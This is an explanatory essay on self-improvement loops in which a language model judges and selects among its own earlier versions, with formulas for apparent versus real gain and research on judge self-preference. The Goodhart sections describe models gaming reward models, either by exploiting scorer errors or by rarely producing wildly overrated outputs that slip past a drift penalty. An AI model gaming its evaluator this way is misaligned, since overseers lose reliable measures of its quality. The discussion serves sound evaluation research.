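# Can a model improve by judging its own earlier versions, or does it only fit its own judgments?

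## What it means for a model to judge its own earlier versions

Developers usually have several versions of a language model, from different points in training and from before and after edits to the instructions and software around it. Some self-improvement methods keep the older versions, have the model rate them, and continue from the one it rates highest. It is an open question whether this makes the model better or only brings it closer to what it already rates highly.

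Suppose a developer has five successive versions of a model and gives each the same 1,000 questions. The newest, version five, then scores each of the 5,000 answers out of ten. Version four averages 7.4, version five itself averages 7.2, and the other three average less. So the developer goes back to version four.

An answer key that played no part in the marking can help distinguish discovery from self-confirmation. If version four got 720 questions right and version five got 660, the marking led to a discovery, perhaps that the last round of training damaged a skill. If both versions got 660, version four received a higher mark without being more accurate. Version four might write longer, more confident answers, to which version five gives higher marks. That would be self-confirmation, because the developer would have learned about version five's habits as a marker but nothing about which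 version to use.

The developer can't tell the two cases apart until they see the answer key. The apparent gain is the rise in the judge's own marks, here from 7.2 to 7.4. The real gain is the rise on an outside measure that had no role in the selection. An outside measure is one that does not depend on the judge's opinion, such as a proof checker, hidden tests, known answers or human ratings.

### What counts as an older version

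In the most literal sense, a model's earlier version is an earlier set of its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the numbers that represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to each other. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them at one moment. SPIN, a training method covered in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), uses an old checkpoint by training the model against its previous iteration.

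The weights can also stay frozen while the code around them changes, in which case an older version is an earlier state of a program. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, observing and acting until it meets a stopping condition. Its harness is the prompts, tool definitions, memory and control code around the model. Since a harness is mostly text, an agent can edit its own. In a 2026 post about their Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe the standard recipe for coding, in which the agent edits its code, runs a test suite, keeps whichever version passes more tests, and repeats.

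A system prompt is the part of a model's input text that applies throughout a conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. The models started from an empty prompt, called L0, and wrote L1, then L2, and so on, so the older versions are short documents that anyone can read.

Finally, an earlier version can be a stored output, such as a first draft of an essay or last month's answers to a set of maths problems. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a model judging its own output to a researcher who writes a first draft and then works out what it lacks. The model itself need not change between the draft and the critique.

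These cases differ in how long a change lasts. A polished draft helps with one task, while edits to weights or to a harness carry over to every later task. The cases differ less than one might expect in what the judge examines. Neither a human nor a model can tell whether billions of weights are good by reading them, so the judge reads what each version produces on a sample of questions. A judge could read a prompt or agent code directly, but it would then be rating a description of behaviour, and a well-written prompt may still produce worse answers.

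### The loop

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that a wide range of self-improving systems have one step in common: the system suggests an edit, tries it on a limited number of tasks, and adopts it only if the result beats the current version's. With storage of older versions added, the full loop looks like this:

1. Propose. The model produces a candidate, such as a revised answer, a rewritten prompt, a code edit or a newly trained checkpoint.
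2. Store. The candidate joins the archive, the set of versions available for later use. (Simpler systems store only the current best and throw the rest away.)
3. Judge. Something scores the candidates or compares them with each other.
4. Select. The system picks a candidate on the strength of those scores.
5. Build. The selected candidate becomes the starting point for the next proposal, and the loop returns to the first step.

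The developer with five versions went through this process once and stopped at selection. Most systems repeat it many times, which greatly affects how errors behave.

Judging usually takes place on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. If the tasks have known answers, the score is the share a candidate gets right. If they don't, a common substitute is a language model used as a judge, which either marks one answer at a time or picks the better of two. The second method gives a win rate, the share of comparisons a candidate wins against a named opponent. A win rate doesn't measure absolute quality, since a version can beat a terrible predecessor 90% of the time and still be bad. It also depends on how the comparison is run. In one of Stroganov's checks, the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, with no sign of which prompt produced which, and a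 verdict counts only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

A held-out set is a group of questions that the developer doesn't use to propose or select candidates, so that they can be used as a check afterwards. Once the developer starts choosing candidates by their scores on the set, it is no longer held out.

Building on a selection can be as simple as copying a prompt or branching from a piece of code. It can also mean changing the model's weights, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs to make them more likely and penalises undesirable ones to make them less likely. The reward can come from people, from a mechanical check such as whether the final answer is correct, or from the model itself. When it comes from the model, the process is self-training, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) defines as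 a model learning from its own judgments.

The other kind of training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and pushes the model towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that this feedback works at the level of whole responses. The model learns what a better response looks like, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it learns to imitate a specific text word by word. But a pair records only which answer the judge preferred, so training may teach the model some reasoning or just to write longer answers, depending on whether the judge chose the answer for its reasoning or its length.

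The judge used in training may be the same model that is being trained. A fixed judge stays frozen at one version, while a moving judge updates along with the model it scores. *What Is Missing* hypothesizes that a fixed judge offers a stable target even if it is the weaker critic, whereas a moving judge's critiques change whenever the model improves or regresses. A moving judge also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. If the average score rises from 7.4 in the first round to 7.9 in the sixth, the difference could come entirely from changes in the judge.

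### Luck and bias

An apparent gain can be false because the selected candidate scored well by chance or because it has features the judge always overrates. Correcting for chance does not correct for the judge's bias.

Luck can mislead even a developer with a perfect answer key. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a benchmark score is only an average over a small sample of tasks, so choosing the top scorer rewards a lucky draw of tasks as well as ability. For example, if all five versions would answer 66% of all possible questions correctly, but the developer tests them on only 100, each version's score will typically differ from 66 by about five. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the five will score 71 or 72 on average. The developer would then report a gain of about five points that isn't real, and on 100 new questions the winner would, on average,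 score 66. Versions of one model share many of their mistakes, which makes this effect smaller.

A model used as a judge may score the same answer 7 one day and 8 the next. Averaging several scores reduces this random variation, but reducing the luck in which questions were drawn takes new questions. With either source of luck, the score that picked the winner is a poor guide to how good the winner is. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) formalizes this for choosing the best of several candidates. Reusing the scores that selected the winner can overstate its quality, while one fresh score of the winner allows an unbiased estimate.

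Reusing the same small set of questions over many rounds of selection creates a further problem. Hu and Tang define a version's inflation as its score on the questions used to select it minus its accuracy on held-out questions. Once an inflated version ranks first, every later candidate has to beat a score that was partly luck. A better candidate can then lose to the inflated version, which Hu and Tang call lock-in.

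Bias is consistent error. If version five adds half a mark whenever an answer has headings, it will do so on new questions too, however many times it repeats the grading, so averaging its scores only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. When a model grades work from its own model family, the most worrying bias is self-preference, the part of a judge's preference for its own text that the quality of the text does not explain.

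A simpler problem arises even without favouritism. If a model has learned a false rule of algebra, it will use the rule in its answers and then approve of it when marking them. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop, in which the generator and the evaluator make the same mistakes because they share weights. A check by the same model is therefore much weaker evidence than a check by someone who learned algebra elsewhere.

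A held-out set does not correct for the judge's bias if the same judge marks it. The guarantee in Shah and Li covers the winner's expected score from that judge, which the bias distorts. A developer can reduce the effect of luck with more questions and repetitions, but correcting for bias takes information from outside the judge.

### What "better" refers to

All of this assumes there is a fact about which version is better. For some questions there clearly is, such as whether a proof checker accepts a proof or a program passes its tests. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, and "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators without one. They accordingly rank formal verifiers highest, followed by tests and other feedback from running code, then learned judges, and finally the model's own confidence. Feedback from running code is reliable but incomplete,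 since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

For other questions, someone has to choose a standard first. Whether one essay is better than another depends on the reader and the purpose, so "version four writes better essays" is neither true nor false until someone makes it more specific, for instance "a panel of working editors prefers its essays in most blind comparisons". Changes in values are even harder to judge. If a rewritten system prompt makes a model blunter and less comforting, some people will call that an improvement and others a decline, and more test questions won't settle the disagreement.

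Stroganov's improvement condition is an extreme case of this. The model is instructed that what "better" means "is entirely up to you to decide". If the model's own standard is the only one used, any change it approves of is an improvement by definition, and discovery can't be distinguished from self-confirmation. To distinguish them, someone has to judge the changes by a standard the model did not write, or at least by one it wrote down before seeing the candidates.

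Many tasks are only partly testable. Tests can check whether code runs, for example, but whether a colleague could maintain it is partly a matter of taste. Where no test exists, it may still be possible to test the judge. Iacob and colleagues do this with an anchor, a fixed set of real examples with known answers, and replace the old evaluator only if a new one does better on the anchor. They caution that this also makes the evaluation depend on what the anchor can measure.

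### Choosing among versions and building on them

A developer who only chooses among existing versions can do no better than the best of them. If version four is the best of the five, with 720 correct answers out of 1,000, even a flawless judge can't raise the score above 720. Choosing among the versions' answers separately for each question raises the limit. If at least one of the five versions is right on 850 of the questions, a judge that always picked the right answer would score 850, but it would still miss the other 150.

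Using older versions as material differs from judging them, because the next candidate can contain something that no older version had. An old draft can be revised, and old answers can be paired for training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement partly by this reuse, in which outputs or experiences from earlier stages supply stronger training signals for later ones. The code for the Red Queen Gödel Machine separates the two activities. One step adds a new variant to the tree of agents, and another tests an agent already in it. An agent with a mediocre score may still be worth keeping because it can have a good descendant.

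A system that builds new versions, rather than only choosing among existing ones, can produce something better than the best existing version. It is limited by what the model can propose and whether its judge can recognise a better candidate. The result can also be worse than any existing version. A bad judge choosing among five versions can at worst return the worst of the five, but when the system builds on the judge's choices, a mistake carries into the next proposal, and into the next judge if the judge is also being updated.

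## What theory says such a search can gain

Bias and luck both separate a judge's score from the quality of what it scores, and a short formula shows how much each of them costs. Call a candidate's true quality Q, meaning what a perfect outside measure would show. The stable bias B is the error that returns whenever the judge scores that candidate, such as extra marks for headings. The noise e changes from one scoring to the next. The judge's score is the sum of the three:

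J = Q + B + e

Only differences between the candidates' scores matter here. A judge that adds half a mark to every score is biased, but the bias doesn't change how it ranks the candidates.

### Picking the best of N

Suppose that Q, B and e are independent of each other and follow normal distributions (bell curves), and that the system picks the highest-scoring of N candidates. Var stands for variance, a measure of spread, and SD for standard deviation, its square root. On average, the highest of N draws from a bell curve lies m_N standard deviations above the mean, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. So the winner's score beats the average candidate's score by

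apparent gain = m_N × SD(J)

Only part of this is quality. With normal variables, the best estimate of a candidate's quality rises in a straight line with its score, and the slope of the line is Cov(Q,J)/Var(J). (Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.) Since Q is independent of both errors, Cov(Q,J) is just Var(Q). Multiplying the apparent gain by the slope gives

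real gain = m_N × SD(J) × Var(Q)/Var(J) = m_N × Var(Q)/SD(J)

If there are ten candidates, with Var(Q) = 1, Var(B) = 1 and Var(e) = 2, then Var(J) = 4 and SD(J) = 2, because variances of independent quantities add. The apparent gain is 1.54 × 2 = 3.08, and the real gain is 1.54 / 2 = 0.77. Of the other 2.31 points, 0.77 come from bias and 1.54 from luck. If the judge scored the winner once more, the luck would drop out on average, leaving an apparent gain of 1.54, still twice the real gain.

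The judge could also score every candidate several times and use the average, which shrinks the noise but leaves the bias alone.

| How the judge scores ten candidates | SD(J) | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once each | 2.00 | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| Average of ten judgments | 1.48 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| Endless repetition | 1.41 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Perfect judge (no bias, no noise) | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

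Averaging ten judgments per candidate achieves nearly all the gain possible from repeated judging, and the remaining shortfall, from 1.09 to 1.54, is entirely due to bias. Averaging lowers the apparent gain while raising the real one, so a developer who looked only at the judge's scores would conclude that it had made the search worse.

If candidates are easy to produce, it is better to use a hundred judgments to score a hundred candidates once each than to score ten candidates ten times. Scoring a hundred once each gives a real gain of 2.51 / 2 = 1.25. This advice depends heavily on the errors following a bell curve.

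### When selection makes things worse

Independence is a generous assumption, because a judge's bias may well depend on how good the candidate is. If it does, Cov(Q,J) becomes Var(Q) + Cov(Q,B), and

real gain = m_N × (Var(Q) + Cov(Q,B)) / SD(J)

This is negative whenever Cov(Q,B) is below −Var(Q), which means the judge adds, on average, more than a point of undeserved credit for each point of quality a candidate lacks.

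For example, the model with a false rule of algebra marks wrong answers right and right answers wrong on questions that depend on the rule. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the model's bias is −1 on right answers and +1 on wrong ones, so Cov(Q,B) = −2 × Var(Q). The more candidates it searches, the more likely it is to find a wrong answer that it marks right. Something similar could happen with essays if the judge rewards confidence and the better-informed drafts hedge.

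The condition can be met only if the bias varies more between candidates than quality does, since a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size. In the worked example, bias and quality vary equally, so at worst selection would leave quality unchanged. The risk is probably greatest late in a search, when the surviving versions are about equally good and differ mainly in style.

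The judge's own scores don't show when the real gain is negative. If the example is changed so that Var(B) = 4 and Cov(Q,B) = −1.5, Var(J) is still 1 + 4 − 3 + 2 = 4 and the apparent gain is still 3.08, but the real gain is −0.38. Repeating the judgments doesn't expose the problem either, since the scores settle to the same spread in both cases. It also lowers the real gain to −0.54, because without the noise the bias has more influence on the choice.

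### The ceiling of a fixed archive

Selection from a fixed archive can return nothing better than the archive's best member. Under the normal model, a perfect judge gains m_N × SD(Q) on average. An imperfect judge gains that amount multiplied by the correlation between its scores and quality, which is 0.5 in the worked example. Better judging can increase the gain only by bringing this correlation closer to 1.

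Further progress therefore needs new proposals. Drawing more from the same source helps slowly, since going from a hundred candidates to a thousand raises m_N only from 2.51 to 3.24. Building on the winner could be much faster. Suppose each round's ten candidates scatter around the last winner as widely as the first ten scattered around the original. Each round then adds 0.77 of real gain, so five rounds add 3.85, whereas a single choice among fifty candidates adds 1.12. The winner's bias also grows by 0.77 a round, so its score rises partly because of features that the judge overrates.

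That calculation assumes that the proposals keep varying as much as they did at the start and that the judge keeps ranking them as accurately. Whether real models come close to this has to be tested, and most research on the question uses a different quantity.

### The generation-verification gap

A model may be better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a definition. Let A(f) be the average quality of model f's answers on an outside measure. A judge g gives each answer a weight, for example 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Write f[g] for model f's answers after this weighting, which with weights of 1 and 0 just means throwing away the failures. Then

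gap(f, g) = A(f[g]) − A(f)

When f and g are the same model, the gap is the real gain from filtering its own answers. For a single question, the gap equals the covariance between weight and quality, divided by the average weight. It is therefore positive exactly when the judge's weights tend to rise with quality. This is the same condition as in the normal model, but here it holds without assuming normal distributions.

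A model that already answers 99% of questions correctly can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. If the model then trains on the filtered answers, its accuracy rises by at least the absolute gap minus whatever it loses by copying them imperfectly.

The experiments used 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and a model judged each answer once. On school and competition maths, small models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. So did some mid-sized models when the judge only labelled answers correct or incorrect, but medium and large models had positive gaps when they reasoned before giving a verdict. With the more reliable kinds of verdict, the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the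 model.

The gaps were small in absolute terms. In one comparison using Qwen-2 72B, the best single method gained 2.5 percentage points, while keeping only answers that passed three kinds of check gained 3.65. The checks agreed only weakly, so asking in a different way may remove some of the bias that remains when the same question is repeated. Part of the improvement could also come from the stricter filter.

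Song and colleagues also let one model judge another's answers. The gap widened as the judge got larger and narrowed as the model that wrote the answers got larger. The gap is measured from the average of the model that wrote the answers, so when a new model judges an older, weaker version, the selected answer can be much better than the old version's average and still be worse than what the new version would have written.

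An easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much simpler than filling one in, yet on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models gained substantially from filtering. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of puzzles and gained 17 points, while Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% and gained nothing.

### Facts, where the gap can vanish

The gap nearly disappears on trivia questions. Song and colleagues used 3,610 of them, and no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. They had expected this, since a model that never learned who won a match has little basis for checking an answer about it.

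In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that the gap between recognising a fact and stating it depends on how much exposure a model has had to that fact. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested at each stage whether a model could state a fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one. With too little exposure, a model could do neither. With more, it could recognise facts that it couldn't yet state, and with enough exposure the gap usually closed.

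Commercial models showed the same progression. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When the question included a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Share prices get far more coverage, and for recent years the gap between recalling and checking them closed. Lottery numbers never fully reached that stage.

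This doesn't directly contradict the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers and did not test whether a model could use its recognition to choose among its own attempts. A model presumably finds its own wrong answers plausible, which would make them harder to reject.

Two of their other findings are relevant to keeping older versions. When they trained models further on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the earlier facts collapsed, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. A newer checkpoint might therefore recognise a correct answer in an older checkpoint's output that it could no longer produce itself. That would be a real discovery from the archive, though the study did not test this. But when they changed a fact and trained on the new version, models gave the new answer yet accepted both the old and new answers as true, so such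 a judge couldn't tell an outdated answer from a current one.

### Whether a model can learn from itself

A general objection to this kind of self-improvement is that no information about the world enters when a model writes the answers, marks them and trains on the best. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing a message can never increase the information it carries about its source. Everything in the loop depends on the original weights and some random numbers, so the final model can't contain more information about which answers are true than the first one did.

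The theorem is correct, but it limits information, not accuracy. A sudoku's clues and rules fix its only solution, so writing out the solution adds no information, yet finding it takes work. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual reply that models have "hidden knowledge" that is hard to get at, and that self-improvement uses computation to make it easier to use.

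This reply works better for reasoning than for facts. A model cannot calculate a lottery number that it never stored. When Davidson and colleagues gave models more reasoning effort, it did not meaningfully change how often the models could state facts or how well they could verify them overall.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden knowledge might consist of answers that it gives a high probability but that are hard to find. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the most likely first token needn't begin the most likely answer. For example, a model might start its answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40%. After "A" it splits evenly between ten continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After "B" it continues in the same way nine times out of ten, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Always choosing the most likely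 next token leads to "A" and misses the most likely answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer can be extremely hard in general.

They call shifting a model towards the answers it rates highest "sharpening". In their main analysis, the rating is the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. In the simplest method, the model writes N answers to each prompt and trains on the most likely one. The aim is a model that gives the original model's most likely answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

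The cost depends on coverage, which is how often the original model already produces its likeliest answer. Let C be the average over prompts of one divided by that answer's probability. If the probability is 1 in 20 on every prompt, C is 20. A few bad prompts can dominate it: a probability of one in a million on just 1% of prompts pushes C above 10,000. The main result is that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the method succeeds with

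C × log|Π| / (δ × ε²)

samples, where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. Huang and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method that draws the same number of answers for every prompt can do much better, apart from the factor of δ. A variant that decides prompt by prompt how many answers to draw needs fewer samples, with ε in place of ε² in the formula. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on C, but it needs further assumptions, including that the likeliest answer beats the runner-up by a clear margin.

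The result for the simple method assumes that the network can represent the selected answers. It proves that a model can move efficiently towards answers it already rates highly. It doesn't prove that sharpening makes the model more accurate, because it doesn't assume that the most likely answer is correct. Whether sharpening improves the model depends on a separate assumption, that the model gives better answers higher ratings.

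Huang and colleagues tested this premise on maths, logic and science questions. Picking the most likely of 50 answers beat picking one at random for every model and task. It often, but not always, beat the stronger baseline of taking the most likely token at each step. Training on the selected answers raised Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy on competition maths by 19% relative to that baseline, but by only 2% on school maths. These gains are somewhat flattering because they chose model-task combinations that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

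### Why progress slows

A model that sharpens successfully uses up its own advantage as a judge. Once it nearly always gives the answer that it would have selected, there is little left to select. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with a pair of equations that they model on potential energy in physics. Let S be the model's average uncertainty about the answers that it writes, and V its uncertainty about the answers that it selects from several attempts. Lower is better for both, and the gap is G = S − V. The assumption is that the gap drives progress:

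dS/dt = −α(kG − b), dV/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t counts rounds of training, and α, β, k and b are constants. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b). If α is larger than β, the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and S levels off after falling by α/(α − β) times the starting gap's excess over b/k. The model's initial advantage in selecting over writing therefore limits how much it can improve. In one fit, to a small model with only basic training, the excess halved about every three rounds.

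The slowdown follows from assuming that α exceeds β, meaning that writing improves faster than judging. If judging improved as fast as writing, the gap would remain and the equations would predict steady progress. The equations also leave out collapse, in which further training on a model's own judgments makes the model worse.

Exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainties closely over ten rounds, but many curves that level off would fit ten points, and the uncertainty measure comes from the model itself. Accuracy is better evidence, and Phi-4-mini's rose from 30% to 45% on the competition maths problems it trained on, without using the answer key. Some of that gain may come from better formatting. In a similar experiment, Song and colleagues found that two models gained more in the first round than their gap could explain, because training had taught them to use the answer format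 that the marking required.

Song and colleagues also provide the stronger evidence for the slowdown, because they measured the gap against correct answers. On school maths, it fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. Training improved the typical answer and raised the chance that at least one of a few attempts was right. But it lowered that chance for many attempts, so even perfect selection among them would find a right answer less often.

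Outside information can raise the limit. When Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with ones from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, final accuracy on competition maths was 1.2 points higher for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points higher for Llama-3.2-3B than with self-improvement alone. Whether the outside answers came early or late made little difference. On school maths, where the self-improved models were already close to DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, the outside answers brought no clear benefit.

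### Very wide searches

A developer can also widen the search by generating more candidates. This always helps a little if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, but in some of the tests by Huang and colleagues, accuracy fell as N grew. One cause was a weak model whose ratings carried little information. Another was that short answers have higher probabilities, so a wider search found answers that skipped the reasoning.

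Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, which corresponds to B and e together. The effect of extreme selection depends on how common enormous discrepancies are. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, the quality of the selected candidates keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If quality has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, under which enormous discrepancies are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, quality rises at first and later falls back to that of a random pick.

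With bell curves, an extreme score most likely comes from a good candidate that also had a sizeable error in its favour, whereas with heavy tails it most likely comes from a single enormous error that could have happened to any candidate. If a judge gives an absurdly high mark to one answer in a million because of some odd string of characters, this almost never matters in a search over ten answers but decides the result in a search over ten million. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal is safe only for picking the top 14% or a larger share. Picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

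*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves related results for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. The paper also shows that a common safeguard, penalising a model for drifting too far from its starting point, can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. The model can get an enormous reward by very rarely producing a wildly overrated output, which incurs almost no penalty and makes the model no more useful.

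The evidence that real judges have such errors is weak so far. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to score answers. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, one reward model's scores were close to a bell curve, and a deliberate attempt to find texts with extreme scores turned up nothing dramatic. A judge that marks out of ten can't make an enormous error, but its scale may be too coarse to separate the best candidates. Song and colleagues found that the most common mark models gave their own answers was ten. When candidates tie for the top mark, a wider search only adds more candidates to choose from at random.

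Errors that depend on quality may be the bigger problem. In an earlier experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, heavy optimisation against small reward models eventually lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the outputs that exploited the reward models' errors were also bad. Errors that depend on quality can mislead the search even if they have light tails. For example, if a judge makes large errors only on middling candidates, nearly all the extreme scores belong to middling candidates, even if the errors average out to zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the judge tends to overrate candidates more the worse they are, and maximising the score drives quality to its minimum.

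These are mathematical constructions, and Song and colleagues saw a milder effect in practice. They had models compare their own answers in pairs, with the winners advancing to the next round. The gain per round generally shrank as the tournament went on, which they think happened because the surviving answers were the most likely to benefit from the judge's mistakes.

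## Do judges favour their own text, and that of older versions?

A stable bias can remove most of the gain from a search, but we need measurements to know how biased real judges are. For a search over older versions, the direction of the bias matters as much as its size. A model that favours its own text will tend to reject an older version's answer even when that answer is better. If it favours text from any related model, it may accept older versions' answers too easily. If all models favour the same kind of prose, using another company's model as the judge won't help much.

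### Recognising and favouring one's own text

The best-known early evidence comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human-written summary of every article, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise the same articles. They then gave each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. One task was to choose the better summary, which measures self-preference, and another was to identify the model's own summary, which measures self-recognition. Because models often favour whichever text comes first or last, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

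In a study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. To test whether recognition drives this preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Their accuracy rose above 90%, and across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. The researchers also labelled summaries with their authors' names, but swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled with their own name, while on CNN/DailyMail the swap made no clear difference.

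GPT-4 may have preferred its own summaries because they were better, and the study had no human verdicts on the same pairs to rule this out. It does offer some evidence against this explanation. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their preferences for themselves added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 gives itself 70% against Llama 2 and Llama 2 gives itself 50% against GPT-4, at least one of them must be wrong.

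But this can happen without any favouritism. Suppose GPT-4's summaries deserve to be chosen 70% of the time and GPT-4 judges them accurately, while Llama 2 chooses at random. The shares would then be 70% and 50%. Llama 2 was in fact a very poor judge, reversing 89% of its choices when the order of the summaries changed, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

### Subtracting quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, try to remove the effect of quality by subtracting an estimate of it. The judge compares its own answers with another model's, and a panel of three unrelated models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) votes on the same pairs. Then

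bias score = share of wins the judge gives itself − share of wins the panel gives it

Suppose a model and a rival answer 100 questions, and the model's answer is better on 60 of them. When the model judges, it picks its own answer on 54 of those 60 and on 16 of the other 40. It picks its own answer 70 times in total, 10 more than the 60 times it was better, so its bias score is +10 points.

The subtraction can change the conclusion. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated itself. Comparing Qwen's figure with the 50.0% that Llama gave it would have suggested self-preference instead.

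Bias varied greatly with model size. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) had a bias score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Extra reasoning ability had no consistent effect. Of three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the two reasoning models scored 4.8 and 0.6, and the ordinary one scored 2.6.

Part of the bias seems to come from style. Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B judge its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Its bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, with little change to their content.

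The panel's verdicts are an imperfect measure of quality. They matched human annotators' verdicts on 74 of 100 sampled pairs, although the overall win rates from the two were close. If the panel and the judge overrate the same style, the subtraction removes that shared bias from the score.

The score also counts bad judging as self-preference. If a model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time but it votes at random, it picks itself 50% of the time and gets a bias score of +42. The smallest Qwen model, whose opponent had 140 times as many parameters, got almost exactly that score.

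### Someone else's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control for bad judging. They look only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, according to an answer key or to other models, and record how likely the judge is to vote for it anyway. They then replace it with a third model's answer that also lost to the rival, and have the judge vote again. The estimate of self-preference is

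excess = P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for another model's losing answer)

In the invented example, the judge voted for its own answer on 16 of the 40 questions it lost, or 40%. If it would have voted for another model's losing answer on 14 of them, or 35%, then favouring its own text accounts for five percentage points. The other 35 points come from how hard the judge finds these questions, whoever wrote the answers.

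Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the two news datasets from 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing summaries about half the time, but they voted for other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more often. This weakens the original finding on its own data, though GPT-5, not people, ranked the summaries.

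Some self-preference remained after the control. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. The remaining self-preference also grew with model size, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. On AlpacaEval, it was around zero for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, then 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

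The two results are compatible. Small models often vote almost at random. The bias score counts this as self-preference, and the control removes it. Large models lose fewer comparisons, so their votes for their own losing answers add little to an overall win rate. The overall score also subtracts the deserved wins a judge failed to give itself from the undeserved wins it did give itself, so it can be near zero even when the judge makes many mistakes of both kinds. In the invented example, +10 is 16 undeserved wins minus six deserved wins that the judge failed to give itself.

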